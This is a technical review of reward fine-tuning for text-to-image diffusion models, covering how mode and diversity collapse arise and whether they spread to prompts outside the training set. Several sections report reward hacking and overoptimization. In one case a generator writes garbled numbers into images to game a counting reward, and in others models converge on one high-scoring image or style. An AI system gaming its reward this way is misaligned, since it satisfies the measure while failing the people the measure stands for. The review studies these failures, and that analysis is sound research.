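# Training Prompt Set Size and Whether Reward-Induced Collapse Carries Over to Unseen Prompts

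## Reward fine-tuning, prompt sets and kinds of collapse

Reward fine-tuning further trains a working image generator so that its images score higher on an automatic measure, called a reward function. This function might predict how attractive people would find an image, or how well the image matches its caption. During training, the generator makes images for a list of text prompts, the training prompt set. The reward function scores the images, and the algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to favor those that scored well. Tuned models are known to lose variety. They return nearly the same picture each time someone enters a given prompt, or they give every subject the same look. Some early experiments trained on very short lists, one of them only 45 animal names. That leaves open whether the loss of variety is limited to the training prompts or extends to prompts the model never trained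 on, and whether a longer and more mixed list would change the answer.

### From noise to image

Most of these generators are diffusion models. Training corrupts real images with noise in many small steps, and a neural network learns to undo the corruption (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). To make a new image, the sampler starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, commonly 50 times, until a clean picture remains. The network also takes the prompt as input at each step, which steers the result. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most experiments in this field, runs the process on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

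Image generation is random at the start and, with the usual samplers, at every later step. The network computes a mean from the prompt c, the unfinished image xₜ and the number of remaining steps t, and the sampler draws the next image, xₜ₋₁, from a Gaussian distribution around that mean. A random seed fixes all these draws, so different seeds give different cats for the prompt "cat". A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over finished images, pθ(x | c), where θ is the network's weights. A loss of variety is a change in this distribution, so it can't be detected from a single image.

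Two pieces of engineering recur throughout the literature. Classifier-free guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise in the picture twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler mixes the predictions:

ε̂ = w · ε(xₜ, t, c) + (1 − w) · ε(xₜ, t)

With the common weight w = 5, this is five times the prediction made with the prompt minus four times the one made without it, which pushes the image away from what the model would have produced without the prompt. Higher weights tend to reduce variety, so diversity figures are comparable only at equal weights. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round of fine-tuning when they trained only the prediction made with the prompt. They suspected that each update left the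 guidance weight miscalibrated, and they trained the mixed prediction instead.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources than training all the weights. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices, and their shorter dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the change to the weights can be. With or without LoRA, every prompt passes through the same altered network, so training on some prompts can affect the outputs for others.

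### The objective, and who chooses the prompts

The quantity that reward fine-tuning tries to raise is an average:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ], with c drawn from p(c) and x drawn from pθ(x | c)

Reward fine-tuning aims to raise the average reward r of the images that a model pθ generates for prompts drawn from a distribution p(c). Researchers must choose p(c) themselves. Black and colleagues call it a distribution "of our choosing", and they used different prompts for different tasks: 398 animal names for rewards based on file size, 45 common animals for aesthetic quality, and those 45 animals combined with three activities for prompt matching. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained on 40 animal prompts. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the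 45 animals for one reward and a set of 3,200 prompts for another, holding back 48 of the 3,200 for testing.

A prompt outside the training list has p(c) = 0 and contributes nothing to J. Two tuned models with the same J could therefore behave in opposite ways on an unseen prompt such as "toaster". Behavior on unseen prompts is a by-product of how the network generalizes.

There are two main routes to a higher J. Policy gradient methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. DDPO, the algorithm of Black and colleagues, treats each denoising step as an action and follows the gradient

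∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log pθ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x, c) ]

It makes every step on the path to a high-scoring image more probable. Each step is a Gaussian draw, so its probability has an exact formula, while the probability of the whole image does not. The reward function can be a black box that returns a number. GRPO, a later variant, generates a group of images for one prompt and rates each by its advantage, which is the image's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of this division, a group whose rewards run from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the model about as much as one whose rewards run from 0.2 to 0.8, so the updates do not shrink merely because the images have become alike.

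Reward backpropagation, used by DRaFT and AlignProp, takes the gradient of the reward itself. If the reward function is a neural network, this gradient shows how to change each part of the image to raise the score, and the chain rule carries that information back through the denoising steps to the weights. This method needs fewer images but only works with a differentiable reward, so it can't optimize the size of a compressed file. When Kang and colleagues optimized aesthetic scores, both DRaFT and DDPO lost diversity. DRaFT reached high scores, but diversity and agreement with the prompt declined sharply. DDPO lost diversity rapidly without reaching comparable scores.

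### The KL penalty and the pull toward a single image

The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned distribution has moved from the pretrained one, p₀(x | c). The trainer subtracts β times this divergence from the reward. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, set out what follows. The best possible distribution under the penalized objective is

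q(x | c) = p₀(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / β ) / Z(c)

where Z(c) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The pretrained model's images all remain possible, but the exponential reweights them. Suppose two images are equally likely at first and score 0.5 and 0.6. At β = 0.1 the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01 the ratio is about 22,000. As β goes to zero, all the probability gathers on the single highest-scoring image for the prompt, provided there is only one such image. Collapse is then the correct solution to the problem as posed, and a better optimizer would only reach it sooner.

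That derivation gives one image per prompt. But if r depends only on the image x, the same image scores highest for every prompt c, so the unpenalized optimum is a single image for all prompts, however many are in the training set. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but such a reward pushes the model toward it.

The penalty also stops providing a signal to bring back a kind of image once the tuned model no longer produces it. This is because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the algorithm estimates the penalty from images the model currently produces.

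### Reward functions, and which of them see the prompt

Most published experiments use one or more of five scoring models, which replace human judgment with an estimate that takes little compute. Two of the entries below mention CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared numerical space where a picture lies close to its description.

| Reward | Basis of the score | Depends on the prompt? |
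|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Linear model on CLIP's representation of the image, fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 | No |
| CLIPScore | Similarity between CLIP's representations of image and prompt | Yes |
| ImageReward | Model fitted to human ratings of images given their prompts | Yes |
| PickScore | Model fitted to users' choices between images for a prompt | Yes |
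| HPSv2 | Model fitted to human preferences between images for a prompt | Yes |

The distinction in the last column is not clear-cut. People who choose between two images for a prompt respond to general appeal as well as accuracy, so a model fitted to their choices will reward an attractive style to some extent whatever the caption. The aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt at all, so an excellent painting of a horse gets the same score under the prompt "horse" as under "coffee cup".

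A reward can be exploited even when it takes the prompt into account. Black and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe each image, then based the reward on how well the description matched the prompt. When they trained the generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, it learned to write the number into the picture. One image of eight turtles contained the text "sixx ttutttas". This is overoptimization, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. In the same paper, a generator rewarded for images that compress poorly ended up producing pure noise. The team had no general remedy and picked, by eye, the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate.

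### Three kinds of collapse

Papers use "mode collapse" and "diversity collapse" for several different things. One is loss of variety within a prompt, where different seeds give nearly the same image. For example, all the cats look alike and share a pose, though the dogs may look nothing like the cats. Another is a shared style across prompts, where images show different subjects but take on one look or composition, such as a cat, a dog and a shark all appearing as oil paintings against the same orange sky. The most extreme is one image for all prompts, where the model ignores the text and always produces the same picture.

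Kang and colleagues draw a different distinction, between semantic collapse, the loss of agreement with the prompt, and diversity collapse, in which images converge on similar backgrounds and textures. This distinction is useful, but their diversity collapse can include both repetition within a prompt and a style that spreads across prompts, which have different implications for unseen prompts.

Average distances between pairs of images can distinguish the kinds of collapse. LPIPS measures distance by comparing an image-recognition network's internal responses to two pictures. DreamSim compares features fitted to human judgments of similarity. On both measures, zero means identical. *FouRA* (2024), a paper on a variant of LoRA, gives 0.35 as a low LPIPS value and notes that images with the same pose or similar characteristics tend to score low.

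The average distance between images depends on which pairs it includes. The within-prompt distance uses only pairs made from the same prompt with different seeds, while the between-prompt distance uses only pairs made from different prompts. The figures in the next table are invented, and the last column shows what a researcher would report after pooling all pairs from 45 prompts with 32 images each.

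| Model (invented figures) | Within a prompt | Between prompts | All pairs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tuned model A | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Tuned model B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Tuned model C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model A has lost two thirds of its variety within a prompt, but its subjects remain almost as distinct from each other as before. Model B still varies from seed to seed, but changing the prompt now adds hardly any difference beyond what a new seed would add, which indicates a shared style. Model C returns the same image for every prompt and seed. The distances for model B do not show whether it still draws a cat when prompted for one, because a model whose varied images had no relation to the prompt would have similar distances. Checking this also requires a prompt-aware score.

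The table includes a pooled column because pooling is common practice, but pooling hides model A's failure almost completely. With 1,440 images, only about 2 percent of all pairs share a prompt, so the pooled average is nearly the same as the between-prompt distance. Kang and colleagues used this same arrangement for their aesthetic experiments, and showed variety within single prompts through sample images. Lee and colleagues define both an LPIPS average over all samples and one within each prompt, which is better practice, but their main results table gives only the overall average. It was 0.65 for the pretrained model, 0.48 after DDPO and 0.46 after DRaFT, which shows that diversity fell but not which kind of diversity was lost. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) reports CLIP distances separately for hippopotamus, octopus,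 snail and cheetah. PPO, the standard policy gradient method, had the lowest diversity of the methods compared for all four animals.

The measured loss of diversity also depends on the distance metric. In tests by Kang and colleagues on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, DRaFT lowered LPIPS diversity by about a sixth, from 0.59 to 0.49, and DreamSim diversity by a third, from 0.72 to 0.48.

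Prompt-aware rewards do not prevent these losses. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore with GRPO. The reward, rescaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.59, while DreamSim diversity fell from 0.75 to 0.38. With a KL penalty, diversity was only slightly higher, at 0.42, and the reward was 0.55. A stronger penalty would presumably preserve more diversity but gain less reward.

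Older work often reports the inception score, which is poorly suited to this purpose. It runs each image through a classifier with 1,000 fixed categories and computes exp( E[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ), where p(y | x) is the classifier's predicted category probabilities for one image and p(y) is their average over all images. The calculation does not use the prompt. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images as a group cover many categories. It does not measure variety within a category, so it can miss a total loss of variety within each prompt. A model that produced the same picture every time for each of 45 animals could score 45, the maximum for 45 categories. The score can also fall when a tuned model switches from photographs to drawings that are harder to classify, even if the drawings are as varied as the photographs were.

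### Reward transfer and collapse transfer

Suppose a team trains a model on one set of prompts and tests it on another. Reward transfer is a rise in average reward on the held-out prompts. Collapse transfer is a fall in within-prompt or between-prompt distance on those prompts, relative to the pretrained model. The two are different, and reward can rise because collapse has spread to the held-out prompts.

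A collapsed model can still raise its aesthetic score on unseen prompts. In tests by Lee and colleagues, untuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 averaged 5.40 on the aesthetic predictor. If a tuned model answered every prompt with the same picture, and that picture scored 8.0, the model would be useless, yet it would show a gain of 2.6 points on any held-out list where the base model also averages 5.40. It would score no lower there than on its training prompts. In a milder and more realistic case, a model that has learned to render everything as a glowing oil painting will raise its aesthetic score on toasters because the style has spread to toasters. A prompt-aware reward blocks the extreme case, since one picture cannot match every caption, but it allows the milder one to the extent that human raters liked the style.

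Reward gains can also carry over to unseen prompts without collapse, and collapse can carry over without reward gains. A model that has learned to draw the right number of animals might do so for new animals without losing variety, while a style that scores well on animals might spread to coffee cups and score badly there. A reward curve on unseen prompts is not enough to distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires measuring the two distances and a prompt-aware score on the same held-out prompts, with several seeds per prompt, and comparing the results with those of the pretrained model at the same guidance weight.

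## What collapse looks like on small prompt sets

The first DDPO experiments, in 2023, produced a mild form of collapse in which images for different prompts shared a style. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts that were almost entirely about animals. For the file-size rewards, they used 398 names from the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For aesthetic quality, they used 45 names, such as "cat" and "hedgehog". For prompt matching, they combined those 45 animals with three activities, "riding a bike", "playing chess" and "washing dishes", to make 135 possible prompts.

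On a short list, each prompt comes up many times. A DDPO run of 50,000 images makes about 1,100 pictures of each animal on the list of 45, but only about 125 of each on the list of 398. DDPO rescales every reward by the running mean and standard deviation for its prompt, so a picture of a shark counts as good or bad relative to other pictures of sharks. If paintings of sharks outscore photographs of sharks, the update favors painting. When the same is true of the other animals, all 45 prompts push the weights in a similar direction.

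### Drawings, cartoons and empty backgrounds

Under the aesthetic reward, a model that had made naturalistic pictures of animals began to make artistic drawings, probably because the images people had rated highest in the reward's training data were mostly artwork. Under the compressibility reward, which favors small files, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained. In both cases, the change in style directly raised the score.

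The prompt-matching reward relied on image descriptions from LLaVA, a vision-language model. The reward did not include style, yet nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic during training. Black and colleagues suggested two possible reasons but tested neither. In the pretraining data, a bear washing dishes may be more likely to appear in a cartoon than in a photograph, or LLaVA may more easily recognize what is happening in a simple, cartoon-like image.

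*Towards Better Alignment* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different question but provides a partial test. It reran DDPO on the same 45 animals with only one activity each, for a total of 45 prompts. In the runs whose images it compares, the reward was CLIPScore, which does not use LLaVA, yet all the DDPO images still took on a cartoon style. How LLaVA processes images therefore cannot be the whole cause, although CLIP may also match a simple drawing to its caption more easily than a cluttered photograph.

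Hu and colleagues also trained on two other kinds of prompt, with 40 prompts in each list. One kind named a fruit or vegetable and its color, such as "red apple" or "purple grape". The other described two objects and their relative position, such as "dog on boat" or "chair under umbrella". On both lists, the backgrounds of the DDPO images tended to become a single color. Hu and colleagues don't mention the images turning into cartoons on either list.

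Apples and umbrellas are common subjects of photographs, so the pretraining explanation correctly predicts cartoons for the chess-playing animals and none for the fruit, but it does not predict the empty backgrounds. A scoring model that processes simple images more easily would favor empty backgrounds because they leave only the objects named in the prompt. The single-color backgrounds also resemble what Black and colleagues got when they rewarded small files, though CLIPScore does not depend on file size. Both explanations are probably partly right, with the scoring model favoring simple images and the pretraining data determining what a simple picture of the subject looks like. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would compare the scores of cartoons and photographs that match a prompt equally well.

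Some evidence also suggests that scores based on LLaVA's descriptions are unreliable. Hu and colleagues made 768 pairs of images that shared the first 19 of 20 denoising steps and looked identical. Many pairs still differed by more than 0.01 in the description-based score, while fine-tuning raised the average score by only 0.01 to 0.03. With CLIPScore, almost all pairs differed by less than 0.01. If description errors mostly lower the score, a style that LLaVA describes reliably would score higher.

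The choice of reward also affects the style when the prompts stay the same. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained on the 45 animal names with the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 in turn. The images looked quite different from one reward to the next, and HPSv2 generally produced more colorful and less photorealistic pictures.

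In most of these examples, the images still show the requested subject but drift toward a style shared across prompts. This drift can also reduce variety within a prompt. For example, if the base model produces both photographs and drawings for "fox", a model that produces only drawings has lost some of that variety. When Hu and colleagues generated several images for "a fox riding a bike", the DDPO versions had almost no background beyond a single color.

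### One score for the whole process

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to sparse reward. DDPO credits every denoising step with the finished picture's single score, even though, by their account, early steps set the layout, middle steps refine the style and late steps improve the details of objects.

Suppose the model makes two images for "a bear washing dishes". One is a cartoon bear at a sink full of plates, and the other is a photograph of a bear with no plates. The cartoon scores higher because of the plates, but DDPO also raises the probability of the steps that produced the cartoon style. After many such updates, the model draws cartoons even for prompts that a photograph would match equally well.

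The team tested how much the later steps affect the final image by generating groups of three images that shared their early steps and then diverged. When the images diverged with 14 of the 20 steps left, 43 percent of the groups contained both a well-matched and a poorly matched image. With two steps left, 8 percent still did. One final score is therefore a poor guide to whether the shared early steps were good.

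Their method, B²-DiffuRL, uses such groups for training. The sampler denoises one picture as far as an intermediate state xτ, copies it three times and finishes each copy with different random noise. If the three include scores both above and below the prompt's average, the algorithm keeps the best and the worst. Apart from a correction for images made with slightly older weights, it then follows the gradient

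∇J = E[ Σₜ ( ∇ log pθ(x⁺ₜ₋₁ | x⁺ₜ, c) · r⁺ + ∇ log pθ(x⁻ₜ₋₁ | x⁻ₜ, c) · r⁻ ) ], with t running from τ down to 1

where the plus and minus signs mark the best and worst image, r⁺ is a positive normalized reward and r⁻ a negative one. This makes the path from xτ to the best image more probable and the path from xτ to the worst image less probable. If xτ already has the look of a cartoon, all three copies end as cartoons. The difference in their scores must then come from something else, such as the plates, and the cartoon style gains nothing from the comparison. The steps before xτ are also left out of that update.

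The other half of the method determines where the copies diverge. Training begins with the last 14 of the 20 steps and gradually extends backward to cover all 20, so the model learns the easier, less noisy steps first.

The design only partly protects variety. It removes style from the comparison only if the style is already fixed at xτ, but the first branching point comes after just six steps. As the training interval grows, the three copies have less in common, until they share only their initial noise. When all three score on the same side of the average, the algorithm trains only on the most extreme one, so no second image cancels out its style.

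After 25,600 scored images, Hu and colleagues measured diversity with the inception score:

| Training prompts | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1: animal and activity | 1.3179 | 1.2886 | 1.3127 |
| Template 2: color and fruit or vegetable | 1.4133 | 1.3323 | 1.3579 |
| Template 3: two objects and their position | 1.3582 | 1.3273 | 1.3348 |

The inception scores are all close to the minimum of 1 because the team replaced the usual classifier with CLIP's image encoder, so they are not comparable with inception scores in other papers. DDPO's score, measured as its distance above 1, was about 9 percent lower than the base model's on template 1, 20 percent lower on template 2 and 9 percent lower on template 3. B²-DiffuRL's was about 2, 13 and 7 percent lower.

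B²-DiffuRL therefore avoided about four fifths of DDPO's loss of diversity on animals, but only about a third on fruit and vegetables and a quarter on pairs of objects. Branching worked best where the drift was a change of style, which is what it was designed to prevent. Testing the two halves of the method separately on template 1 also showed that branching helped preserve diversity. Most of the loss remained on the other two templates, so either branching only partly removed the effect of sparse reward or something else was also reducing diversity.

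The inception score cannot show whether variety was lost within prompts or between them. The team ran each experiment with three seeds but reported no spread for these scores, and the two methods differ by only 0.0075 on template 3.

Sparse reward also does not directly compete with the two explanations Black and colleagues gave. It explains how a style can spread without improving the match between image and prompt, but not why that style is a cartoon. Hu and colleagues also point to the pretraining data to explain the cartoon style.

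### From similar images to a single image

Reward backpropagation has led to more severe collapse. When Clark and colleagues applied their method, DRaFT, to the aesthetic reward and the 45 animal names, the images improved at first, but the model later collapsed and produced "very similar high-reward images". Their small-scale runs used 8,000 images (2,000 updates of four images each), or fewer than 180 per animal. A 50,000-image DDPO run makes about six times as many per animal, so the number of times a prompt comes up does not determine how far the collapse goes. The speed of the optimizer seems to matter more, since DRaFT raised the aesthetic score over 200 times faster than DDPO.

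That comparison uses corrected figures for DDPO. Clark and colleagues point out that the original DDPO paper's aesthetic results came from a buggy implementation. Kevin Black reran the experiments for them, and the corrected run reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 images. The original curve is therefore unreliable for judging how high the aesthetic score can go before images start to look alike.

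It is unclear which kind of collapse DRaFT produced. The paper describes very similar images in one place and a collapse to a single high-reward image in another, and it gives no distances within or between prompts. The DRaFT model that Lee and colleagues trained on 40 animals kept about 70 percent of the base model's average LPIPS distance, so it was far from repeating a single image. The difference may reflect how long each team trained.

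Clark and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking and see it as a sign that existing rewards are deficient. This interpretation is convincing for the aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) contains the clearest report of collapse to a single image. The researchers' method, AlignProp, at first sent the reward gradient back through the entire denoising process, and within two training epochs the model generated the same image for every prompt. In reporting this, the researchers don't say which reward or prompts they used. Their aesthetic experiments used animal names (50 by their count, although the DDPO list they refer to has 45), but their HPSv2 experiments used 2,400 prompts, so the collapse may not have happened on a small prompt set.

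One plausible cause of the collapse is what Prabhudesai and colleagues describe as overoptimization, in which full backpropagation quickly drives the reward too high. This fits their objective, because the reward depends only on the image and is therefore maximized by repeating the highest-scoring image for every prompt.

The other possibility is unstable training. Very large updates could damage a network so badly that it ignores the prompt, whatever the reward favors. Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode as they pass back through more denoising steps. Strictly limiting the size of the gradient improved training substantially when they backpropagated through all 50 steps, but made almost no difference when they used only the last one. Their full-backpropagation run on a large prompt list ended with a lower reward than the one-step version (0.303 against 0.347 on HPSv2, from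 a starting point of 0.270), but they do not report that it collapsed to a single image. The AlignProp paper does not give the reward of its collapsed model, which would help to distinguish the two causes because an overoptimized model should score very highly, while a damaged one might not.

Prabhudesai and colleagues solved the problem with randomized truncation. For each update they draw a number K uniformly between 0 and 50 and send the gradient back through only the last K steps. If K takes whole values, the step that is k steps from the end contributes to the update only when K is at least k, which happens with probability

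P(K ≥ k) = (51 − k) / 51

The final step contributes 98 percent of the time, a step halfway through about half the time, and the first step 2 percent of the time. The formula does not reweight the steps to compensate, so on average the early steps influence training much less than they would under full backpropagation.

This matters because early steps largely determine what a picture shows. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the LoRA weights for different parts of the denoising process and found that the early steps contributed mostly to the content and the later steps to fine detail. Truncation limits how directly the reward can change the content, but training still affects the early steps because the same weights act at every step. Clark and colleagues found that even training through the last step alone changed the whole process.

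Randomized truncation reached a reward of 3.30 on HPSv2, on a scale where untuned Stable Diffusion scored 2.74, compared with 3.14 for a fixed K of 10 and 2.91 for a K of 1. Human raters also preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's, both for quality and for agreement with the prompt. A model that gave the same image for every prompt would presumably have failed on agreement, so randomized truncation appears to prevent the extreme case. The paper does not measure diversity, so it is unclear how much variety remained within each prompt, and it lists overoptimization as an unsolved problem.

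### Attempts to prevent collapse

Clark and colleagues tried two ways of keeping DRaFT's images varied under the aesthetic reward. The first was dropout, which randomly disabled parts of the aesthetic predictor. This changed the predictor slightly each time, so exploiting one particular weakness would not consistently earn a high score. The images collapsed even when dropout disabled 95 percent of the units. One reason may be that every version of the predictor scored images without using the prompt, so a single picture could score well under all of them.

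The second was an extra reward for differences between images in the same batch, measured by LPIPS or by Euclidean distance between pixels. To save computation, the team compared each image with only one other, by pairing the batch with itself in reverse order. Neither distance gave satisfactory results. A large weight on LPIPS made the images more varied, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made them overly stylized.

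The way the bonus pairs images may be part of the problem. If each image in a batch has its own prompt, drawn at random from 45, only about one pair in 45 shares a prompt. The bonus then mostly rewards differences between images of different subjects, such as a cat and a shark, and does little to keep pictures of cats varied. Computing the bonus from several images of the same prompt would address loss of variety within a prompt more directly.

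The same paper compares three ways to limit overoptimization in general: stopping early, adding a KL penalty and scaling down the LoRA weights after training. Scaling replaces the tuned weights W₀ + BA with W₀ + αBA, where W₀ holds the pretrained weights, BA is the learned change and α is a number below 1. This moves the model partway back to the original. The team trained on HPSv2 and checked whether PickScore, which was not used in training, also rose. Scaling gave the best results, and unlike the KL penalty, it does not need a new training run for each setting.

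This test used a large prompt set and measured only the images' scores from a second preference model. It does not show that scaling restores variety on a set of 45 animals, although any model moves back toward the pretrained one as α falls and so should regain some of its variety. The KL penalty was also limited, because it compared the tuned and pretrained models' noise predictions only at the last denoising step and did not directly restrain the earlier steps.

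A fuller version of the penalty appears in Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, a policy gradient method developed at the same time as DDPO. Their concern was that a model trained purely on a learned reward might overfit to it and lose the skill of the original model. They wanted to penalize the KL divergence between the tuned and pretrained distributions of finished images, but no exact formula for this exists. Instead they use an upper bound that adds up the divergences at the individual steps:

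KL( pθ(x | c) ‖ p₀(x | c) ) ≤ Σₜ E[ KL( pθ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ‖ p₀(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ) ]

Each step is a Gaussian draw, and the tuned and pretrained models use the same variance σₜ², so each term on the right reduces to the squared distance between the two models' means, divided by 2σₜ². In practice, the penalty keeps the tuned model's prediction close to the pretrained model's at every step.

Fan and colleagues report that KL regularization helps with failures such as deteriorating image quality, which is a different problem from loss of variety. Their experiments mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. With only one prompt, we can't observe a style spreading across a list of prompts, so collapse can appear only as a loss of variety among the images for that prompt.

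Hu and colleagues also ran DPOK, a plain policy gradient and direct preference optimization on their 45 animal prompts. DPOK's inception score was 1.2785, slightly lower than DDPO's 1.2886, even though DDPO has no KL penalty. The plain policy gradient, which lacks the clipping that DDPO uses to limit the size of each update, scored lowest at 1.2462. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse images, scored 1.2895. Adding B²-DiffuRL raised the scores to 1.3005 for DPOK, 1.2896 for the plain policy gradient and 1.3051 for direct preference optimization, but all three stayed below the base model's 1.3179.

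The DPOK result is weak evidence against KL penalties. In the formula that Hu and colleagues give for combining DPOK with their own method, the penalty measures the distance from the model just before the latest update, not from the pretrained model. Such a penalty slows training, but it does not stop small changes from adding up to a large one. If their plain DPOK runs used the same penalty, we can learn little from them about penalties that measure distance from the pretrained model.

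Black and colleagues did not use a KL penalty. They cited work suggesting that in practice it may do no more than early stopping, and instead chose a checkpoint by eye for each method. The drawings and cartoons therefore come from models that the team still considered healthy. They show how DDPO's images looked before they began to deteriorate, but not how similar the images would have become with more training.

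In one experiment, Black and colleagues followed training further, on just the four prompts that Fan and colleagues had used for DPOK: "a green colored rabbit", "four wolves in the park", "a dog and a cat" and "a dog on the moon". They trained a single model on all four with ImageReward, using LoRA and Stable Diffusion v1.5, and tracked the aesthetic score as an independent check. After 20,000 images, the model had a higher ImageReward score than DPOK on every prompt, and its pictures were still of high quality.

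The aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" had begun to fall within 25,000 images, or about 6,250 per prompt. Black and colleagues took this as the start of significant overoptimization, though they considered it neither severe nor unreasonably fast. A loss of variety would not necessarily show up in the aesthetic score. The run shows that results for prompts trained together can start to deteriorate at different times, so a single checkpoint may come too late for one prompt while others are still improving.

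## How training on some prompts changes images for others

In theory, reward fine-tuning should not change the images for untrained prompts. The optimum under a KL penalty, q(x | c) = p₀(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / β ) / Z(c), is a separate distribution for each prompt c. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) derives the same formula for a generator that takes no prompt, and training on 45 prompts means solving that problem 45 times. The best distribution for "cat" depends on how the pretrained model draws cats and how the reward function scores them, not on other prompts such as "dog" and "toaster".

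An image generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on 45 animal prompts can also change its images for "toaster". If it instead stored a separate row of image probabilities for each prompt, the training would change only the 45 animal rows and leave the "toaster" row at its pretrained values.

When a model is trained on prompts about cats, the KL penalty does not directly protect its images of toasters. The objective of Fan and colleagues averages both the reward and the penalty over the training prompts, so training never compares the tuned model's toasters with the pretrained model's. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that adding the penalty to a diffusion model in the usual way also biases the result, because some starting noise leads to better rewards than other starting noise. But this bias arises separately for each prompt, so it can't explain why training on cats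 would affect toasters.

### One network for every prompt

Suppose one training step on prompt c moves the weights by η∇J(c), where J(c) is the average reward on that prompt and η is the step size. For a small step, the average reward on another prompt c′ changes by about

ΔJ(c′) ≈ η ∇J(c′) · ∇J(c)

The dot product is positive if the two prompts need similar changes to the weights, zero if the changes are unrelated and negative if they conflict. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, give a related formula for a single image. If τ′ is the path from noise to one particular picture for c′, then

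Δ log pθ(τ′ | c′) ≈ η ∇ log pθ(τ′ | c′) · ∇J(c)

This second formula is more useful for studying collapse because it doesn't contain the reward on c′. A training step that makes images of cats more painterly can also make painterly images of toasters more probable, even if the reward function would score those toaster images badly.

Most work with these formulas concerns language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a version that links two inputs through a neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how far a weight change made for one input moves the output for another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares the gradients of different prompts to find out when improving one makes another worse. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026) applies the kernel to diffusion models, but to compare noise levels rather than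 prompts. Zhang and Liu did not measure how well the gradients of different prompts align, so the support for the shared-weight argument in image generators comes from its consequences.

Prompts with similar encodings are likely to have similar gradients. An encoding is the set of numbers that the text encoder produces from a prompt and passes to the denoising network. Black and colleagues trained only the denoising network and froze the text encoder, so "tiger" has the same encoding after training as before. If "cat" and "tiger" have similar encodings, and the network responds smoothly to them, then changing how it draws cats will tend to change how it draws tigers. This is an inference, since Black and colleagues did not check whether prompts with closer encodings changed more.

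The nearest evidence comes from concept erasure, which edits a generator so that it can no longer draw something. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "cup" reduced its image accuracy to below 10 percent with every method tested. Accuracy for "wine glass" also fell, from over 90 percent to under 50, and the drop was generally larger for concepts more similar to the erased one. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing one concept mostly affected related concepts and had little effect on the rest, apart from two that behaved abnormally. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that even methods that edit only the part of the image showing the concept can weaken the generator's ability to draw related concepts.

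Erasure aims to change one concept, whereas reward fine-tuning changes the images for many prompts in similar ways, so the effects of reward fine-tuning could spread further. The dot product in the one-step formula is the same in both directions, but *Fantastic Targets* found that erasing concept A could affect concept B differently from how erasing B affected A. A full training run changes the weights enough that the first step's dot product no longer predicts the result exactly.

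### The prediction without a prompt

Classifier-free guidance connects prompts more directly. At a guidance weight of 5, the mixed prediction ε̂ that DDPO trains is five times the prompted prediction minus four times the unprompted one. The sampler uses the same unprompted prediction for every prompt, so changing it affects images for all prompts, even those unlike the training prompts.

A simplified calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose training could adjust the two predictions independently, and the reward would rise if ε̂ moved in a direction g. A gradient step moves each prediction in proportion to its weight in the mixture, so the prompted prediction moves by 5ηg and the unprompted one by −4ηg. The mixture for the training prompt then moves by (5 × 5 + 4 × 4)ηg = 41ηg. For an unseen prompt whose prompted prediction has not changed, the mixture at the same noisy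 image still moves by (4 × 4)ηg = 16ηg, which is 39 percent as much.

In a real network, the prompted and unprompted predictions share weights and partly move together. If the unprompted prediction and every prompted prediction shifted by the same amount, the mixture would also shift by that amount (5 − 4 = 1), for both trained and untrained prompts. The favored direction g also differs between training prompts, and only the part these directions have in common would build up in the unprompted prediction.

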